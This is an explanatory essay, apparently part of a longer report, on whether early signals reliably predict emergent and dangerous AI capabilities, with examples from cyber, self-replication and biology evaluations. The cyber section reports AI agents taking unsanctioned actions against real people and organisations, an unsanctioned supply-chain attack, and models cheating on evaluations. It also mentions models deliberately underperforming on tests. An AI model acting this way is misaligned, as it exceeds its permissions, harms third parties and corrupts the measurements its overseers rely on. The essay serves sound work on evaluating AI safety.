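Ruan and colleagues published their forecasts before the outcomes were known. They first reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three numbers, which capture about 97% of the variation between models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those numbers to the error on a harder task:

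error = h·σ(β·S + α)

Here S is the set of three capability numbers, β contains their weights, and α shifts the curve. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and h sets the maximum error. The curve was fitted to 47 weaker models and tested on 30 stronger ones, the largest of which used 75 times the computing power set as the cut-off for the weaker group.

Ruan and colleagues published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and by 1 September had checked them against 20 newly released models. They report that the forecasts for tasks known as emergent were accurate, including for Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable open models. The formulas also predicted performance much better than training compute did. The forecasts for a mathematics benchmark followed the general trend but were somewhat off when models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

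This design prevents researchers from choosing models after the fact. If a new model had scored well on the standard benchmarks and failed the harder task, the failure would have counted against the forecast. But the tasks were still selected, and the four main ones came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. When Ruan and colleagues added newer benchmarks, they kept only those on which some existing models already scored above a trivial level, which excluded two benchmarks. They did this because researchers cannot fit a curve if every model scores at the floor. The method therefore cannot be used for a capability that no model has begun to show.

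The forecasts also give less advance warning than they seem to. An analyst needs a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks to predict its performance on the harder task, and those scores are available only after the model is trained. To make a prediction before training, the analyst must estimate the scores from the planned compute. This is possible because the main capability measure rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family of similar models, but it adds another source of error.

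In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether the next generation of models would do better at a task when current models perform no better than guessing. They found that fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) makes the ability appear in less capable models. They varied the number of examples and fitted a curve that predicts when the ability will emerge. In some cases they could accurately predict whether it had emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

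Snell and colleagues tested fine-tuning as an early sign of new capabilities on four benchmarks where large models had already shown the jump. None of the four could have produced a false alarm, which would be a task that small models can learn through fine-tuning but larger models never manage without it. The result is therefore similar to a detection rate, and the only indication of its size is the phrase "in some cases".

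The models in both studies are now old, and the exact results matter less than the designs. Both studies made predictions that could have failed, Ruan and colleagues about new models and Snell and colleagues about when an ability would appear. Neither study tested whether its method would predict an ability that never appears.

### What happens with less selected tasks?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data to test whether small models' loss in predicting text can be used to predict larger models' performance on particular tasks. After a suitable transformation, performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setting could change the trend completely.

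If researchers chose four tasks at random from such a collection, all four would follow the trend about 2% of the time. Researchers who report success on four out of four have therefore either found a better method or chosen favourable tasks. Ruan and colleagues did use a different method, based on benchmark scores instead of loss, so the 39% can't be applied directly to their forecasts. The 39% is also not a predictive value, because a task can depart from a linear trend and still be predictable with another curve. The data came from earlier studies of scaling, so this collection is not a random sample of what models might learn to do either.

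*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also cites the 39% figure and notes that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it. It lists tasks with inverse scaling, on which larger models do worse. These tasks are among the cases missing from lists of emergent abilities. Anyone who treated a falling loss as a sign of improvement on such a task would have raised a false alarm.

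*Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a more encouraging finding from 2025, that loss does correspond to capability across model sizes and architectures if the training data stays the same. A precursor that works for one developer's models may therefore fail for another's, so researchers should look for false alarms among models trained on similar data.

### Training models that cannot acquire the capability

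Howe measured false alarms directly by training models that could not acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. For example, if "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier, a model capable of induction predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". Researchers already knew of a precursor to induction, a component called a previous-token head, which looks back one token.

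Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the precursor appeared before induction in every run, by a median of 975 steps. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The precursor gave no false alarms in another 15 models that could not learn induction because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer.

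Howe then constructed a language in which looking back one token is useful even without induction. In this language the precursor appeared in every run, including all ten in which induction could not develop. The detection rate and the false alarm rate were both 100%, so the precursor could not predict whether induction would develop.

A stricter rule worked better. It raised the alarm only when the precursor and an early improvement in the model's behaviour appeared together. Howe fixed this rule before seeing the results, and it produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. It also produced none across all 33 blocked runs in the project, although the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11%.

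Howe also committed to forecasts before training three new batches of models, and the predicted intervals contained the actual time in 10 of 10, 9 of 10 and 5 of 5 runs. Howe had to change the rule between the second and third batches because it assumed a fixed lead of about 975 steps, and halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) more than doubled the lead. The new rule multiplied the alarm time by about 1.19.

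The results for grokking were less encouraging. In one collection of runs on algorithmic tasks, no signal detected grokking with a false alarm rate of 5% or less. Some networks that developed the right internal structure but never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalising. Another signal that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning produced false alarms when Howe tested it on new runs. Internal progress like that measured by Nanda and colleagues may therefore not always lead to generalisation.

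This is a single-author preprint about one ability in very small models, and Howe recorded the forecasts in a personal code repository instead of with a third party. As with the beehives, the design can't provide a base rate, because Howe decided how many runs to block.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI researchers have an advantage over ecologists because they can repeat a training run with a new seed or remove whatever the capability depends on. When the false alarm rate for a small model is missing, they can therefore usually measure it with more work. Developers of the largest models face the same problem as ecologists because, as Howe points out, they have only one run of each model and no versions with the capability blocked for comparison.

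Boettiger and Hastings' argument about chance collapses is harder to apply because it depends on random shocks. In their main experiment, Nanda and colleagues used all the training data for every adjustment, so there were almost no shocks after the random starting point. Their results point to steady progress, in contrast to an earlier suggestion they mention that grokking results from a random walk among solutions that fit the training data, which would resemble a chance transition.

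The timing of induction in Howe's 30 runs is also unlike a chance escape. If each step carried the same small probability of a jump, the longest of the 30 waits would typically be more than 100 times the shortest, but it was only 1.31 times the shortest. Chance affected the timing slightly, but a more regular process drove the change.

When a plot shows an ability jumping as model size increases, each point is a separate model, not a later state of one system. Researchers therefore cannot mistake the last part of a random fall for a warning, as they can with a population that collapsed by chance.

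The jump in capability may also be less real than a collapse. Ruan and colleagues point out that a smooth but steep improvement can look like a discontinuity if only five models cover a wide range of sizes. Some capabilities are also easier to reverse than a critical transition. Howe found that induction developed in one small public model and partly disappeared later in training.

The problem of missing false alarms applies much more clearly to AI, and in one respect it is worse there. Ecologists can test variance and autocorrelation on many lakes because both indicators come from a general theory. Nanda and colleagues note that they have no comparable theory of when a jump will occur. Researchers therefore need a different precursor for each capability, and to find one they often have to study a model that already has the capability. This gives them more freedom to choose a signal after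 the fact, and a false alarm rate measured for one precursor does not apply to the next.

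## Do precursor tests for dangerous AI capabilities share the flaw, and how could they be checked?

Tests for dangerous AI capabilities start from a threat model, which describes how a system could contribute to serious harm. Evaluators can therefore choose the tests before any harm has happened, whereas most of the precursors in research on emergence came from models that already had the capability. Choosing the tests in advance largely avoids selection on the outcome. But like the studies of collapsed lakes, these tests do not show how often a precursor appears without the harm following.

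### From a threat model to a test

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how precursor tests usually work. Evaluators first ask how future systems could cause harm, and which capabilities a system would develop before it could do so. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Evaluators then design tasks that stand in for these earlier capabilities and try to get current models to do those tasks. If a model succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until it has put sufficient precautions in place.

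Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, base their account of precursors on event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold step by step. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes precursors as "but for" skills, meaning a certain action is impossible without them, and proposes that standards bodies agree on a common list.

If a skill is necessary for the harm and the test measures it properly, the detection rate is 100% by definition, as it was for the blood type in the courtroom example. But the false alarm rate can still take any value. When the detection rate is 100%, an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by one divided by the false alarm rate. If half of the systems that never become dangerous also pass the test, an alarm doubles the odds. If all of them pass, as happened in Howe's artificial language, an alarm leaves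 the odds unchanged. Anyone who treats a passed precursor test as proof that harm is likely commits the prosecutor's fallacy in its original form.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, avoids this mistake in describing RepliBench, its benchmark of the component tasks of self-replication. A test of this kind is most informative when the model fails. AISI says that models that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate on their own, but it does not claim that models that can do them all will be able to replicate.

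Even the perfect detection rate depends on assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart consider hard to justify. A system might develop the dangerous capability without the precursor. Evaluators might not draw out everything a model can do, or the model might deliberately underperform. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that the dangerous capability could appear after the precursor but before the next scheduled test, or that both could appear at once.

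### Thresholds without scores

The same work reports that the first safety frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly discussed a "safety buffer" between precursor capabilities and dangerous ones, and that OpenAI's relied on one implicitly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses threat models to set capability thresholds and tests to check whether a system is approaching them. It defines a threshold as the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools.

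*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar threshold from another developer, which a model meets if it gives "material uplift" beyond public research and internet search. The reviewers gave that developer 11% for risk modelling, partly because it had not set out a causal pathway from the model's help to the harm.

Neither threshold includes a test score. This gives developers room for judgement, but two evaluators could agree on every result and still disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold. People could easily conclude that the warning had been clear if an incident followed, or that the model had never reached the threshold if none did.

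### Cyber: the harder test soon followed

AISI built a simulation called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a newer Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

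In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed all 32 steps.

So the precursor rose and the harder result followed about two months later. The harder result would have been difficult to predict from the average of 16 steps, though. If all the steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time. Opus 4.6 never finished, which suggests that a few hard steps were stopping it. Another model with the same average could need one more advance to finish, or several.

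AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI did not present its fitted curve as a prediction, but a developer that had scheduled its safeguards by either estimate would have been late.

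Finishing a simulation is still not the harm in the threat model. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The result shows that partial success on a test preceded full success on the same test. This is much more like watching a population fall towards its threshold than forecasting the fall.

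Later events make the outcome harder to classify. In the summer of 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Its October follow-up examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. These events look like the predicted outcome if the threat model concerns agents that act without permission, but not if it concerns criminals who use a model to break into companies. Evaluators who define the outcome afterwards can make the precursor look right or wrong.

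The measurements can also mislead. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score may rise because a model has found a way around the task. Scores also depend on how many tokens a model can use. AISI allows 2.5 million per task when it estimates trends and up to 100 million in the simulations, and says that a higher limit would probably improve performance further. Changing the limit can therefore produce a rise in the precursor, just as better instruments can in a climate record.

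### Self-replication: still waiting

AISI describes precursors as skills upstream of hazardous capabilities, and uses them to track dangers such as self-replication. RepliBench covers skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power without help. Press coverage in December 2025 reported that success on such tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, and that AISI thought success in the real world was unlikely. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also described fast increases.

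AISI says that several of the skills are improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. Its summary covers the five best-performing models from the third quarter of 2025, so it predates the jump in cyber performance. According to techUK, a trade association, the same report found more precursors of autonomous behaviour but no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

Nobody can call this a false alarm without a deadline for the outcome. When models failed nearly all the component tasks, evaluators had a good argument that the models could not replicate. The rise to a 60% success rate has already made that argument much weaker, but the test does not provide an equally strong argument that they can.

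### Biology: high scores, little help in the laboratory

Biology is the only one of the three cases in which researchers ran a controlled trial of whether benchmark performance carries over to practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, say people often interpret benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench as predicting how useful a model would be to a novice. They chose the models for their trial partly by performance on the virology test and on ProtocolQA, another biology benchmark.

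AI models' scores on virology tests looked alarming. One of the people who ran the trial notes in a post for METR (2026), a research non-profit, that OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22% on portions of the virology test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help.

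People with access to models also do much better on such tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). All of the tasks were done on a computer.

Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks and gave about half of them access to AI models. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that represent part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

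The models may still have helped. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the intermediate steps. A pooled analysis that the researchers added afterwards suggests that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the effect could be zero. The trial is fairly good evidence against a fourfold improvement like the one on the computer tasks, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

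Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a different explanation for the gap in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a planning step that required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the model group as getting this step right, but only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The rate for novices in general is probably lower, because those who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

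The lack of manual skill in the benchmarks therefore only partly explains their failure, because the models also gave bad advice on a computer-based problem of the kind they were supposed to be good at. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could show more benefit. MATS's *Active Site*, a page about projects at the non-profit that ran the first trial, mentions a 2026 study. That study's results would show whether the benchmark scores were a false alarm or an early warning.

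### What three cases can establish

| Case | Precursor | Outcome | Did it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Half the steps of a simulated attack | The complete simulated attack | Yes, in about two months |
| Self-replication | Success on component tasks | Replication in the real world | Not by late 2025 |
| Biology | Benchmark scores above those of experts | Novices succeed more often in a laboratory | Not measurably, with mid-2025 models |

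In a report on the cyber case alone, the precursor would appear to be right every time. Across all three cases, it was right once, and the 95% confidence interval for its predictive value runs from 1% to 91%. Even that calculation is generous, because the cyber outcome was only another test, while the self-replication outcome was an event in the world. If the cyber outcome also had to be an event in the world, it would be unclear whether any of the three outcomes had followed.

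It will take time to collect more cases. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no track record of accurate forecasts, and that there may be few generations of models before some are dangerous. Trials are also slow compared with the pace of releases. METR puts the cost of the biology trial at $1.9 million and reports that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running.

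The cases are not independent either. According to the METR post, many benchmark scores are highly correlated across fields, and a single factor accounted for most of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' data. If general ability improves, the precursors for cyber attacks, self-replication and biology may all rise in the same year, in which case three alarms provide little more information than one. Barnett and Thiergart also raise the possibility that a third factor produces the precursor and the danger together, leaving no time to react.

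Evaluators can check for this by predicting each outcome from a model's general ability alone, then adding the specific precursor and seeing whether the predictions improve. If they do not, average benchmark scores would serve just as well as a warning.

A precursor may also be correct and still appear to fail, because people act on it. According to Hindustan Times, results like those from the virology test influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards. Suppose harm would have followed 4 of 10 alarms, but safeguards prevented it in 3 of those 4 cases. The public record would show harm after only one of the ten alarms. The METR post recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, which is sensible for safety but makes the record harder to interpret.

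One solution is to measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, under controlled conditions, and use that as the outcome. Hong and colleagues, for example, gave participants models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Another is to wait until others can use similar models without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. A study that allowed only three months for the outcome to appear would therefore mostly measure how well the closed models' safeguards worked.

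### A fair check

A fair check begins with a register that evaluators complete before they run the tests. For each capability, they record the precursor task, the score that counts as an alarm, the outcome it is meant to predict, the time limit, and who will decide whether the outcome has occurred. They also fix the computing budget and how hard they will try to get the best performance from the model.

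The register has to include every capability that evaluators monitor, not only those that seem likely to produce an alarm. Some details may be too dangerous to publish because they could show an attacker where to look. In that case, evaluators could deposit the full register with an independent body and publish the number of entries, so that none could be removed unnoticed.

They also need a rule for tests that become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains came mostly on the difficult ones. Replacing old tasks is reasonable, but any alarm an old task raised should stay on the record, and its replacement should be added to the register before anyone knows how models perform on it.

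At the deadline, the evaluators publish all the results, including every false alarm and every outcome that came without an alarm. They can then calculate the predictive value directly and compare it with the base rate.

The biology trial came closest to this. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people before the results were known, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. Virologists expected 30% and 40%, and were less accurate than people with a good forecasting record but no special knowledge of viruses.

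Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how future results would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the median forecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. Stating this in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The forecasters expected a repeat to find a success rate with models of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But the study covered one outcome in one field, so it can't provide a predictive value for precursors in general.

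### An invented example with 12 capabilities

The figures in this example are invented. Evaluators register 12 capabilities and test one leading model for all 12 precursors on the same day. They allow 18 months for the outcomes. The model sets off eight alarms.

| Invented figures | Outcome within 18 months | No outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| No alarm | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 12 |

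Of the 8 alarms, 3 were followed by the outcome, a predictive value of 38%. Since 4 of the 12 capabilities reached their outcome overall, an alarm raised the probability only from 33% to 38%. The false alarm rate was 5 out of 8, or 63%. Someone who looked back only at the four capabilities that reached their outcome would find alarms for three of them, and might report that the precursors worked 75% of the time.

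Now suppose that developers added safeguards in response to two of the five unfulfilled alarms, and that the evaluators could observe the predicted outcomes only in the real world. If the safeguards prevented both outcomes, those two alarms were correct and the predictive value should be 5 out of 8, or 63%. If the safeguards made no difference, the predictive value remains 38%. The evaluators should publish both figures and say which alarms they are unsure about.

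They may also notice that a higher threshold would have produced only four alarms, including the three correct ones, for a predictive value of 75%. But they chose that threshold after seeing the results. They can register it for the next round, where its predictive value may be lower.

With eight alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the original 38% runs from 9% to 76%, and it would be wider if the precursors rose together. Narrowing it to about ten percentage points either way would take around 90 independent alarms, or about 17 years at eight alarms every 18 months. Evaluators could collect cases faster by adding harmless capabilities and outcomes that come sooner, such as whether a model that completes half of a simulation later finishes it. They would then have to show that error rates from those cases also apply to the dangerous ones.
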